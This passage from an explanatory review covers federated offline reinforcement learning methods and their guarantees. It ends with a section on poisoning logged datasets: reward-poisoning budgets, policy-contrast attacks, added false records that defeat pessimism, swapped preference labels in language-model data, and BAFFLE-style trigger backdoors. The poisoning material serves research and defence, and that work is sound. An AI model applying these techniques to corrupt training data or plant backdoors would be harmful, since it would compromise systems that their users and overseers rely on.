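FOVA came first on 18 of the 22 tasks. On average it beat DRPO by about 20 per cent on the walking robots and 50 per cent in the mazes. However, one task, HalfCheetah with expert data, accounts for two fifths of the total gain on the walking robots. FOVA's return on Walker2d is 2,919.78 for both medium and medium-expert data, so one of these entries looks like a copying error, but correcting it would hardly change the average.

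These headline figures again come from clients with the same type of data. To test mixed quality, Qiao and colleagues ran eight experiments in which two clients had expert data and two had medium or random data. FOVA outperformed existing methods by about 12 to 56 per cent. It also continued to outperform FEDORA and DRPO as the number of clients rose from two to ten.

Removing either the vote or advantage-weighted regression from FOVA lowered its performance on Walker2d. The clearest numbers on the vote come from a test in which data quality changed over time, from random to expert, then medium-replay and finally medium. Averaged over the four robots, the vote raised the return from 2,773 to 3,004, or about eight per cent. With an extra term that kept the critic close to its previous version, it raised the return from 2,914 to 3,119, or about seven per cent. All four clients went through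 the same sequence, though, so the test measures how well FOVA copes with change over time rather than with differences between clients.

### FORLER: training on the lowest estimate

Qiao and Yue gave up averaging in FORLER. Clients upload their critics, each with two output heads that estimate the same value separately, so $K$ clients supply $2K$ estimates. The server has a log of its own, $\mathcal{D}_o$, and trains a critic on it with the target

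$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_o}\Big[\min_{i=1,\dots,2K}Q_i(s',a')-\beta\log\pi_o(a'\mid s')\Big].$$

The server also trains the shared policy $\pi_o$ to choose actions whose lowest estimate among the $2K$ is high. The logarithm rewards a policy for keeping some randomness, as in soft actor-critic, and the critic's loss includes a CQL penalty. FORLER's critics learn from different logs, unlike those in SAC-N, so a low estimate may mean only that one client has never tried the action.

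On the client's side, FORLER addresses a weakness of gradient training, which improves an action in small steps and can get stuck. Suppose an actor turns right at the obstacle, for a value of 43, and a left turn is worth 58. To get from one to the other in small steps, it would have to pass through driving straight on, which the critic correctly values at −100. FORLER searches for a better action instead:

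1. The client samples a set of actions from a bell curve.
2. It recentres and resizes the curve, giving more weight to actions with high Q-values, and repeats the sampling.
3. It keeps the best action found, $\hat a(s)$, unless the current policy's action has a higher value.

The actor then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[Q_k(s,\pi(s))-\alpha_1\big(\pi(s)-\hat a(s)\big)^2-\alpha_2\big(\pi(s)-\pi_o(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

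TD3-BC pulls the actor towards the logged action, whereas FORLER pulls it towards the action found by the search. This helps when the log is poor, but it removes the safeguard of staying close to logged actions. If the critic wrongly values driving straight on at 75, a wide search will find that action too, and only the CQL penalty and the pull towards the shared policy will discourage the actor from choosing it.

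With 50 samples and five repetitions, the search would need 250 critic evaluations per state. To save computation, clients run the full search only every δ-th update and reuse its result in between. Qiao and Yue found that performance changed little over the values of δ they tried.

In tests with three seeds, FORLER scored higher than FEDORA, averaged CQL and averaged TD3-BC on all four walking robots. In a mixed-quality test, four of six clients had data ranging from medium-replay to expert, and the other two had random data. The random clients barely affected FORLER's shared policy, which again beat FEDORA and averaged CQL. Qiao and Yue present these results in charts without numerical margins, and they did not compare FORLER with DRPO or FOVA.

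The comparison with FEDORA is also flawed because FORLER's server has an extra log, and the paper does not state how large or how good that log was in the tests. An ablation showed that the local search helps, but no experiment separated the effect of the minimum from that of the extra log.

### Mean, maximum and minimum in one state

An example with three honest clients and invented numbers shows how the combining rules differ. At the obstacle, the true value of a left turn is 60, a right turn 40 and driving straight on −100. Client A estimates the value of left turns well. Client B has logged only right turns, so its pessimistic critic undervalues left turns. Client C has never logged driving straight on and greatly overestimates its value.

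| | Turn left | Turn right | Straight on | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 58 | 40 | −20 | |
| Client B | 20 | 42 | −90 | |
| Client C | 45 | 38 | 75 | |
| Mean, equal weights | 41 | 40 | −12 | Left |
| Mean, 79% of the weight on client C | 44 | 39 | 47 | Straight on |
| Maximum | 58 | 42 | 75 | Straight on |
| Minimum | 20 | 38 | −90 | Right |

The best action has the highest equal mean, but only by a small margin. The second mean uses the weights that FEDORA would give if the logs were equally long and client C's overall estimate were 20 higher than the others'. Overestimated actions can produce such a lead, and the action with the highest weighted mean then causes a collision.

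The maximum fails because a single overestimate can decide the result. The minimum can be too pessimistic, as when client B's inexperience rules out the left turn. That mistake carries a penalty of 20, compared with 160 for the collision, so the minimum is attractive where errors are dangerous. As in SAC-N, the minimum becomes more pessimistic with each added critic, and here every client that joins adds one.

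Unlike the maximum in the table, FOVA's maximum is taken separately by each client, using only its own critic. Suppose client C's policy drives straight on, while its log and the shared policy both turn left. C's critic scores driving straight on at 75 and turning left at 45, so the vote picks driving straight on, which causes a collision, and the CQL penalty has to lower the 75. Client B's critic scores its own right turn at 42 and the shared policy's left turn at 20, so B keeps learning from right turns. B starts each round with the averaged critic, which may still favour turning left, but training on its own log can soon reverse that.

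### What the improvement theorems cover

All three papers prove a form of policy improvement, under assumptions that limit estimation error according to how often the log contains each state-action pair. For DRPO, the theorem states that with a large enough $\lambda_2$ and a suitable $\lambda_1$ below it, a client's new policy is with high probability better than both its behaviour policy and the shared policy it received. The comparison with the shared policy rests on the bound

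$$J(\pi)\ge J(\bar\pi)-\text{estimation errors}+\Big(\lambda_2-\lambda_1-\frac{4\beta}{\delta(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)D(\pi,\bar\pi),$$

where β is the strength of the CQL penalty and δ is the smallest share of the log that any state-action pair is assumed to have. With the paper's own values, β = 10 and γ = 0.99, the fraction is at least 400,000. The main experiments used $\lambda_2=0.2$. A pull strong enough to make the bracket positive would leave the client's policy almost identical to the shared one, so the theorem doesn't explain DRPO's results.

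FOVA's bound has a similar difficulty. It compares the ideal shared policy $\bar\pi_k^*$, as client $k$ computes it, with that client's behaviour policy:

$$J(\bar\pi_k^*)-J(\pi_k^b)\ge\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi_k^*,\pi_k^b)-\frac{2\alpha}{\delta(1-\gamma)}-\text{estimation errors}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ. If every pair made up at least one per cent of the log and α were 1, the fraction would be 20,000, while an expert's discounted return on Hopper is around 360. Qiao and colleagues argue that a suitable β makes the right-hand side positive, because the subtracted terms do not depend on β. But a larger β also moves the policy towards the log. For a log with 80 per cent left turns worth 58 and 20 per cent right turns worth 43, the first term falls from 0.87 at β = 5 to 0.32 at β = 50.

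The main statement of a separate theorem in the supplement to FOVA limits how much worse the server's policy can get in one round, but does not guarantee that the policy improves. The proof averages the clients' action probabilities, while the algorithm averages their network parameters, which can give a very different policy.

FORLER's theorem compares a client's actor, which never leaves the client, with the actions found by the local search. It doesn't cover the policy that the server trains on the lowest estimates and sends to every client.

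### What each method needs

| | FEDORA | DRPO | FOVA | FORLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients upload | Actor and critic | Actor | Actor and critic | Critic |
| Server returns | Actor and critic | Actor | Actor and critic | Actor and critic |
| Server's task | Weighted average | Plain average | Plain average | Trains both networks |
| Log on the server | No | No | No | Yes |

DRPO sends the least data per round. On a set of robotic-hand tasks, it took 9.8 seconds per epoch and FOVA took 9.7, about a third less than FEDORA. FOVA's vote took only 0.13 seconds and 70 megabytes of graphics memory. FORLER suits weak devices because it moves part of the training to the server, but its local search adds some work back to the device.

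FORLER's most demanding requirement is that the server have its own log. Qiao and Yue suggest using a public dataset, a substitute for the clients' data, or records that the operator owns and can use freely. A maker of cleaning robots, for example, could record runs in a test flat. But the server trains its policy only in the states that its log contains. If the test flat has no narrow doorway, the policy gets no training on getting through one, even if the clients' critics could accurately estimate the value of actions there.

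### Independent tests and newer methods

Sheng Yue is an author of all three papers, and each method's main results come from its own authors' tests on D4RL. DRPO has the best support beyond its original paper, because Qiao and colleagues reran it to compare it with FOVA. On the twelve tasks that both papers cover, its average return was 3,249 in the original and 3,260 in the rerun. Its lead over averaged CQL was about 30 per cent in the original, where it won all twelve tasks, and 26 per cent in the rerun, where it won nine. It also beat FEDORA on 12 of the 16 walking tasks. The rerun is not fully independent, since Yue and Ju Ren worked on both papers. No outside group appears to have repeated the FOVA or FORLER experiments yet.

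Some newer work returns to weighting clients. *Expected Returns and Policy Inconsistency-Aware Offline Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) weights each client by combining its Q-values with a measure of how far its policy has moved from its logged behaviour. A client with high Q-values therefore no longer gets a high weight if its policy has moved far from that behaviour. The method also rescales the Q-values, which FEDORA's weighting does not do, and weakens the shared model's influence on clients that already outperform it. It can be added to existing methods, and it improved all six tested on D4RL.

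Two other 2026 papers use the Decision Transformer, which treats offline reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. *Edge Learning via Federated Split Decision Transformers for Metaverse Resource Allocation* (2026) pairs each logged state with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. A run with rewards of −1, −1 and 100 has returns-to-go of 98, 99 and 100. The model learns which action followed a given state and return-to-go, so it can distinguish poor runs from good ones without a critic, and a user can specify a high return.

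*Capacity-Aware Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning for Resource-Heterogeneous Edge Clients* deals with clients that differ in computing power rather than data quality. Strong clients train the full model, and weak ones train a reduced version with some parameters masked out. On D4RL, including the weak clients did not ruin the full model, and the reduced model did better than one trained by weak clients alone. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

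## What can be proved when every client is honest?

The theorems for DRPO, FOVA and FORLER do not cover the networks that the server sends out. Proofs that cover the whole procedure exist for simpler models, in which the Q-function is a table or a linear formula. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning: Collaborative Single-Policy Coverage Suffices* (Woo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for FedLCB-Q, a method that keeps a table with one value for every state, action and step. LCB stands for "lower confidence bound", an estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. The clients may have different behaviour policies, but they all face the same environment. Every run lasts $H$ steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

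### How FedLCB-Q combines the clients' tables

1. Each client works through its log run by run. For each logged state and action, it moves the value in its table towards the target $r+V(s')$, where $V$ is the server's latest estimate of what the next state is worth.
2. At scheduled rounds, the clients send the server their tables, along with the number of times they have logged each state and action since the last round.
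3. The server averages each table entry separately, with more weight for clients that have more new records of that state and action. It then subtracts a penalty based on all the clients' counts together.
4. The server returns the new table, the state values and the total counts.

Multiplying out the clients' learning rates and the server's weights gives a simple formula for each entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_{\text{old}}\,Q_{\text{old}}+(H+1)\times(\text{sum of all new targets})}{N_{\text{old}}+(H+1)\,n}-B.$$

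Here $N_{\text{old}}$ counts the records that the clients had used by the last round, $n$ counts the new ones across all clients, and $B$ is the penalty. All new records count equally, whichever client holds them, and each counts $H+1$ times as much as an old record, whose target relied on a poorer estimate of $V$. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the total count.

This solves the problem in the earlier four-client example, where averaging separately penalised critics wrongly favoured a right turn. In the first round of FedLCB-Q, the one client that has logged left turns gets all the weight for that action. If the penalty follows the same rule as before but uses the total count, the scores are the same as with a pooled log, and the robot correctly turns left.

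Clients must disclose their counts. A hospital's counts could reveal how many patients in a given condition received each treatment.

### Two clients with half a path each

The guarantee for FedLCB-Q depends on average single-policy concentrability, which extends the coefficient $C^*$ to many clients:

$$C^*_{\text{avg}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_h^{m}(s,a)}.$$

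The numerator is the share of the best policy's runs that are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at step $h$, capped at $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states. The denominator is the share of logged runs that do the same, averaged over the $M$ clients. $C^*_{\text{avg}}$ is the largest ratio over all steps, states and actions. The cap keeps $C^*_{\text{avg}}$ from growing too large when the best policy visits only a few states.

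Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can take a short way to a junction, for a reward of 1, or a long way, for 0.5. At the junction it can use a wide door, for 1, or a narrow one, for 0.5. The best policy takes the short way and the wide door, and earns 2. Client A has logged 100 runs that all take the short way and the narrow door. Client B has logged 100 runs that all take the long way and the wide door. The next table gives pessimistic values, with a penalty of 0.1 for an action logged 100 times and a value of 0 for an action missing from the log.

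| | Client A alone | Client B alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | 1.3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Long way | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wide door | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Narrow door | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reward that the learned policy earns | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A client learning alone can only repeat the actions in its log. Each log lacks one of the two good actions, so $C^*$ is infinite for each client. Across the two logs, each good action appears in half of the runs. With two states the cap is also one half, so $C^*_{\text{avg}}$ is 1. The combined values produce the best policy, even though no robot ever took both good actions in one run. Choosing at random between the two clients' finished policies at each step would earn only 1.5 on average.

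No algorithm could learn from client A's log alone whether the wide door leads to a crash, because the log would look the same either way. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses this idea in a proof, with models that differ only in the rewards of actions missing from the data.

### How much data, and how many rounds

Woo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible if each client has at least about

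$$T\approx\frac{H^{7}\,S\,C^*_{\text{avg}}}{M\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

transitions. In words, this is the number of steps per run to the seventh power, times the number of states, times the average concentrability, divided by the number of clients and by the square of the permitted shortfall. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the data needed.

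Dividing by $M$ means that the clients split the required data among them. If one client would need a million transitions, ten clients with the same average coverage need 100,000 each, so the total is unchanged. As with pooled logs, a new client does not reduce the amount of data the others need if its log contains nothing that the best policy does.

The formula is more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for planning a real log. With 20 steps, 100 states, a concentrability of 2, ten clients and a permitted shortfall of 1, it gives 26 billion transitions per client. The known lower bound, which holds even for an algorithm with all the logs in one place, has $H^4$ instead of $H^7$ and gives 3.2 million per client, 8,000 times fewer. Part of the gap is not due to federation, because a comparable method for a single log already has $H^6$ in its bound.

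The number of communication rounds is much more practical. Early in training, the clients' tables change quickly and can drift far apart, so the clients need to synchronise often. Later the estimates settle, and each interval between synchronisations can be $1+2/H$ times as long as the last. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to $H$, apart from logarithmic factors, and hardly depends on the number of clients or states. With 20 steps per run and a first interval of 20 runs, a million runs per client take roughly 90 rounds, and ten million take about 24 more. If the interval is constant, the number of rounds grows with the square root of both the number of clients and the number of runs.

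### One exchange between hospitals

Client A could rely on client B's record of the wide door because both robots faced the same door. Hospitals can't assume this, which is why Zhou and colleagues split the reward into a common part and a site-specific one. Their method, FDTR, describes each state and action by a list of features, such as blood pressure or blood pressure multiplied by the dose. The expected reward at site $k$ is

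$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\phi_0(s,a)\cdot\theta^{0}+\phi_1(s,a)\cdot\theta^{k},$$

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding up the results. The coefficients $\theta^0$ are the same everywhere, and $\theta^k$ belongs to site $k$. Transition probabilities are also linear in the features $\phi_1$.

Linear models make it possible to combine logs without sharing them. To fit a line $y=\theta x$ by least squares, one needs only the sum of $x^2$ and the sum of $xy$. If these sums are 10 and 20 at one site and 30 and 75 at another, the joint estimate is 95/40, or 2.375, just as it would be with all the records in one file. FDTR does the same with many features:

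1. Each site runs pessimistic value iteration on its own records.
2. Each site uses the resulting values to compute its Bellman targets, and sends the others the sums of products between features, and between features and targets.
3. Each site adds these sums to its own, fits the coefficients again and derives a new pessimistic policy for its own patients.

For a problem the size of the sepsis study, with 21 features, five time steps and nine care units, this exchange comes to about 20,000 numbers. A single TurtleBot network has more than three times as many connections between its two hidden layers.

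If every log explores the features well, the shortfall at site $k$ is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_0}{N}+\frac{d_1}{n_k}},$$

where $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the numbers of common and site-specific features, $N$ is the number of patients at all sites and $n_k$ the number at site $k$. Only the common part benefits from the other sites' patients. With nine equally large sites and 21 features, cooperation would cut the bound to a third if all effects were common, but by only 14 per cent if six were.

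A single site cannot learn some common effects. A care unit's size is the same in all its records, so only a comparison between units can show how size matters. In the sepsis data, patients in larger units tended to do better under the same treatment, though the effect faded over the five time steps. Zhou and colleagues trained on half of each unit's records and used the other half to estimate how well the policies would do. FDTR scored significantly higher than policies trained by single units and than a majority vote among those policies. The estimate reweights the histories of patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would, and FDTR has not been used to treat any patient.

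### Why the number of sources matters

A maker of cleaning robots may want a policy for a typical flat, but each log comes from a flat with its own peculiarities. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities of each source vary randomly, with expected values equal to those of the target environment.

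Suppose the value of a manoeuvre varies between flats with a standard deviation of 10, and a single measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. With $L$ flats and $K$ measurements in each, the error in the estimated average is typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{L}+\frac{20^2}{LK}}.$$

Taking 10,000 measurements in each of four flats gives an error of 5, while spreading the same 40,000 measurements over a hundred flats, 400 in each, gives an error of 1. Even unlimited data from the four flats would leave the error at 5, because it would add no information about the other flats.

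Shi and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every algorithm. In the worst case, the number of sources that cover each step of the best policy must be at least of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, however long their logs are. Their own method, HetPEVI, subtracts a penalty with two parts:

$$\Gamma=c\sqrt{\frac{1}{L^{2}}\sum_{l}\frac{H^{2}}{N_l}}+c\sqrt{\frac{H^{2}}{L}}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of sources that have logged the action, $N_l$ is the number of records in source $l$, and $c$ absorbs a logarithmic factor. Adding records shrinks the first part of the penalty, but the second part shrinks only with more sources. HetPEVI needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sources, a factor of $H^2$ above the limit. For 20 steps and a permitted shortfall of 1, the limit is 400 sources and HetPEVI needs 160,000, ignoring constant factors. These figures allow for sources that vary a great deal.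 If the designer knows that they vary little, the second part of the penalty can be much smaller.

In HetPEVI, as in FedLCB-Q, different sources can cover different parts of the states and actions that a good policy visits. In a small simulation with two states, 20 actions and 20 steps, HetPEVI consistently beat a baseline that picked at random among policies each trained on a single source.

### One policy for clients that differ

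Carranza and Athey (2023), in *Federated Offline Policy Learning*, ask whether a client is better off joining at all. They study single decisions, such as one choice of treatment per patient, so actions have no effect on later states. The server chooses a weight $\lambda_c$ for each client and seeks the policy with the best weighted average reward. The shortfall in that average is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\mathfrak{s}/n}$, where $n$ is the total number of records and

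$$\mathfrak{s}=\sum_c\frac{\lambda_c^{2}}{n_c/n}$$

is the skewness, which measures how far the weights depart from the clients' shares of the data. For the three robots in the FedAvg example, with logs of 100, 300 and 600 transitions, size-based weights give a skewness of 1. Equal weights give 1.67, which is like having 600 records instead of 1,000. Putting all the weight on the smallest client gives 10, which is like having only its 100 records.

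Size-based weights look best by this measure, but a client cares about its own patients. Its shortfall has the bound

$$R_c\le U\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_c,\mathcal{D}_\lambda)+R_\lambda.$$

$R_\lambda$ is the shortfall in the weighted average. TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how much the client's data differs from the weighted mixture. No amount of data removes this first term. But the bound is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and four equally likely logged actions, $U$ is 12, so a distance of only 0.1 adds 1.2 to the bound.

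Carranza and Athey simulated three clients, one of which differed from the others and held only about nine of up to 10,000 records. When clients were weighted by their number of records, the shared policy eventually served this client worse than a local policy trained on its own kind of data. Raising its weight to about 20 per cent removed that disadvantage and slightly hurt the other two. The local policy was trained on as many records as the whole federation held, so the test isolates the harm from mismatched data, but a real client with nine records could not train such a policy.

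*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that tracking each record's source matters. In its example, the logs of two environments mostly show the action that works well in each. When the logs are merged without labels, two actions appear to earn a reward of 1 and a third appears to earn 0. But each of the first two fails in the other environment and averages 0 over both, while the third averages 0.5. Standard offline learning on the merged log therefore picks the wrong action, however much data it has.

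PERM makes a pessimistic estimate of every candidate policy's value in each environment and picks the policy with the highest average estimate. One part of its error bound falls as the number of environments grows, as with HetPEVI. The other part depends on how well each client's log covers the good policy in that client's own environment, so one client's log can no longer make up for missing data in another's.

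A policy that does well on average can still do badly at one hospital. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case value. Their method, GR-PEVI, fits a linear model for each source and keeps the lowest coefficient for each feature. If two features have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 at one hospital and 0.5 and 0.2 at another, GR-PEVI uses 0.3 and 0.2. That combination matches neither hospital, so the policy also guards against environments that may not exist.

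The worst-case error bound depends on the size of the smallest source, so three sources with 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 runs get about the same guarantee as three with 2,000 each. Pooling the two smaller sources would lower the sampling part of the bound by 37 per cent but add a term for the differences between them. In simulations with these three sample sizes, GR-PEVI had the smallest average shortfall in worst-case value. Xu and colleagues also applied GR-PEVI to records of multiple sclerosis treatment, where estimates on held-out data suggest it improved results at the worst-served source.

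### Where the theorems stop

The methods ask quite different things of the clients' logs.

| Method | Clients' environments | Policy sought | Logs that must cover the good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedLCB-Q | Identical | Best for all | All logs together |
| FDTR | Different | One for each site | Each site's log, for site-specific effects |
| HetPEVI | Variations on a target | Best for the target | All logs together |
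| Carranza and Athey's | Different | Best weighted average | Each log must include every action |
| PERM | Random draws | Best average | Each log, in its own environment |
| GR-PEVI | Different | Best worst case | Every log |

None of these results transfers directly to FEDORA or the other deep-network methods. FedLCB-Q and HetPEVI require few enough states to list in a table. Even a coarse grid for the TurtleBot, with 100 positions, eight headings and three distance levels in each of ten laser directions, has 47 million states, while the twenty logs held 6,000 transitions in total. Linear models avoid the table, but somebody has to supply the right features. For FDTR, they must also decide which effects the sites share. Zhou and colleagues extend their proof to more flexible curves, but learning is then slower when there are many variables.

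FedLCB-Q's averaging also relies on a structure that neural networks lack. A table entry means the same thing at every client, so the server can weight it by how often each client logged that action, whereas a network parameter affects many states and has no count of its own. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists convergence with neural networks in differing environments as an open question. Carranza and Athey's averaging algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy only when the optimisation problem is concave, as it is for some policy classes, such as linear policies.

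*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes problems that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of data, even when the log covers every state and action that some policy can reach. Solving them requires further assumptions about the Q-function or the data.

All six methods also rely on truthful clients. In FedLCB-Q, a client that reports a huge count for an action gets nearly all the weight for that action and also shrinks the penalty. Joint coverage is not enough if some clients may lie. For example, only client B has logged the wide door, so if its records were false, nothing in client A's log would contradict them.

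## How can a logged dataset be poisoned?

The simplest way to poison a dataset is to change only its rewards. Attackers can also alter the recorded states and actions or insert whole false trajectories (runs of consecutive transitions). In preference data for language models, they can swap the label that shows which of two answers a person preferred.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm, and a black-box attacker does not. The black-box attacker may be at only a small disadvantage. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a black-box attack on agents that learn online, in an environment the attacker doesn't know beforehand, and proves that it nearly matches the leading white-box attack. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers an outsider who can alter the rewards of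 several offline learners at once.

Every attacker has a budget for changing the data, because its owner might notice large or numerous changes. Researchers measure this budget in several ways, and which attack uses the least of it depends on the measure. Suppose a log of single decisions at the obstacle holds 99 left turns with an average reward of 60 and 24 right turns with an average reward of 40. A learner without pessimism picks the action with the higher average, so to make it turn right, the attacker has to close a gap of 20.

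| What the budget limits | Cheapest way to close the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records changed | Add 480 to the reward of one right turn | 1 record, or 0.8% of the log |
| Largest change to any reward | Lower every left turn by 10 and raise every right turn by 10 | 10 |
| Sum of all changes | Raise every right turn by 20 | 480 |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | Lower every left turn by 3.9 and raise every right turn by 16.1 | 88 |

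An attack on "one per cent of the data" may therefore be hard or easy to notice, depending on how much it changes each record. The smallest attack that works mainly changes the records of right turns, because the log has fewer of them, unless an attack's size is measured only by its largest single change.

### Reversing a choice through its rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who has full knowledge of the log and the learner but can change only the rewards. The attacker chooses a target policy and seeks the smallest change that makes the learner adopt it. The learner estimates rewards and transitions from the log and computes the best policy for those estimates, without any pessimism.

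Their smallest example has two places, A and B, and two actions, staying and moving to the other place. The log holds one record of each action in each place, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action, in either place | Clean reward | Clean Q-value | Poisoned reward | Poisoned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

On the clean log, staying forever earns 1 per step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Moving once and then staying earns nothing now and 1 per step afterward, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attack swaps the rewards for staying and moving, so the learner moves at every step. This changes four rewards by 1 each, a total change of 2 by the square-root measure.

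That is a large change for rewards of 0 and 1, but half of it provides a safety margin, since Ma and colleagues required moving to beat staying by a full point. Rewards of 0.49 for staying and 0.51 for moving would also reverse the choice.

Much smaller changes are enough when the horizon is long. Suppose a robot must choose between two rooms and then stay there, earning 1.00 per step in the first room or 0.96 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rooms are worth 100 and 96. If the attacker lowers the first reward by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, the rooms appear to be worth 97 and 99, and the robot chooses the wrong one.

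Ma and colleagues prove limits on the cost of the best attack. By the square-root measure,

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,\sqrt{n_{\min}}\;\le\;\text{cost}\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,\sqrt{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of records, $n_{\min}$ is the number for the least-logged state-action pair, and $\Delta$ is the largest gap in value that the attacker has to overcome, including the margin. In the stay-or-move example Δ is 2, so the limits are 0.1 and 3.8. The lower limit shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

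They also prove that an attacker can teach this learner any policy by changing the rewards. The attacker can choose Q-values that favour the target policy, then use the Bellman equation and the estimated transitions to calculate the rewards that would produce them.

In two grid mazes, the changes were 12 and 3 per cent of the size of the original rewards, again by the square-root measure. In a vehicle simulation with 400 logged transitions, a change of only 0.6 per cent sent the vehicle to a point one unit from its proper destination. But the proof for the tabular case requires a log that contains every action in every state, and these learners treat their estimates as exact.

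### Attacking an unknown learner

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents an attack on pessimistic learners whose algorithm the attacker doesn't know. The attack assumes only that the learner finds nearly the best policy the log supports. False rewards won't make such a learner adopt behaviour that is missing from the log, so the attacker has to reverse the ranking of the policies the log supports.

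In the policy contrast attack, the attacker first trains policies on the log. Training with all rewards inverted gives roughly the worst policy the log supports, and further training gives a set of good ones. The attacker then raises the rewards of logged actions that resemble the bad policy's choices and lowers the rewards of those that resemble the good policies' choices. In the tests, the attacker always used a different algorithm from the learner's. The table shows D4RL scores averaged over five runs.

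| Log | Learner | Clean | 30% of rewards inverted at random | Policy contrast | All rewards inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
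| hopper-medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The attack lowered the total score by 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for random inversion, but its effect was very uneven. Four of the six learners lost less than a quarter of their score. Two older attacks, which Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning, each did more damage than this one on one log. One of them cut IQL's score on halfcheetah-medium-replay to 1.7.

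Xu and colleagues let the attacker change a single reward by up to twice the largest reward in the log, a budget they call limited. The total change could be as large as that from inverting 30 per cent of all rewards. The attack stayed effective when they halved the limit on single rewards. On hopper-medium-expert, it also worked against all four algorithms they tried, including ReBRAC.

### Why pessimism does not protect

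Pessimism offers some protection against false rewards. CQL still scored 67.7 on walker2d-medium when every reward was inverted. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) investigated this effect by training about 16,000 agents, many on rewards that were zero everywhere, random or inverted. On some Hopper logs, policies trained on these false rewards beat those trained on the true rewards.

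Their explanation is that pessimism keeps a policy close to the states and actions in the log. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so a policy can only stay close to the logged data for long by keeping the robot upright. A policy that avoids unfamiliar states and actions therefore behaves much like one trained on the true reward.

This protection depends on a narrow log. Several policies produced the medium-replay logs for Hopper and Walker2d, so a policy can stay within the data and behave either well or badly, and only the reward distinguishes the two. Policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse there than policies trained on the true ones. The two largest losses from the policy contrast attack also occurred on medium-replay logs. Pooling data from many sources therefore covers more of what a good policy does, but it also adds bad behaviour that a false reward can promote.

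The damage also depends on the learning algorithm, but the results for CQL conflict. Li and colleagues found that CQL trained on wrong rewards failed almost completely on every Walker2d dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it kept 83 per cent of its score on one of them.

An attacker who can add records has an easier task, because pessimism heavily penalizes only actions with little data. In the earlier obstacle example, no robot had driven straight on, so the penalty of 60 cut the inflated value of doing so from 75 to 15, below the 52 for turning left. Suppose the attacker adds six false records that seem to confirm the value of 75, bringing the total to 129. The penalty falls to 60/√7, or 22.7, and driving straight on now scores 52.3, so the robot chooses it and hits the obstacle.

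Other forms of pessimism have the same weakness. TD3-BC and IQL favour logged actions, which now include the false one. CQL mainly lowers the values of actions that are not in the log. SAC-N lowers its value estimates where its critics' estimates differ, but the critics all train on the same false records, so their estimates for those records may well be similar.

### Backdoors in the log

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses false records to plant a backdoor. The attacker first trains a policy on the log to earn as little reward as possible, then uses it to find a harmful action for each state. Each false record contains a state with a trigger added, the harmful action for that state, and a fairly high reward. A policy trained on the altered log learns to act harmfully when the trigger appears. The attacker needs no access to the environment or the training process, but must present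 the trigger once the policy is in use.

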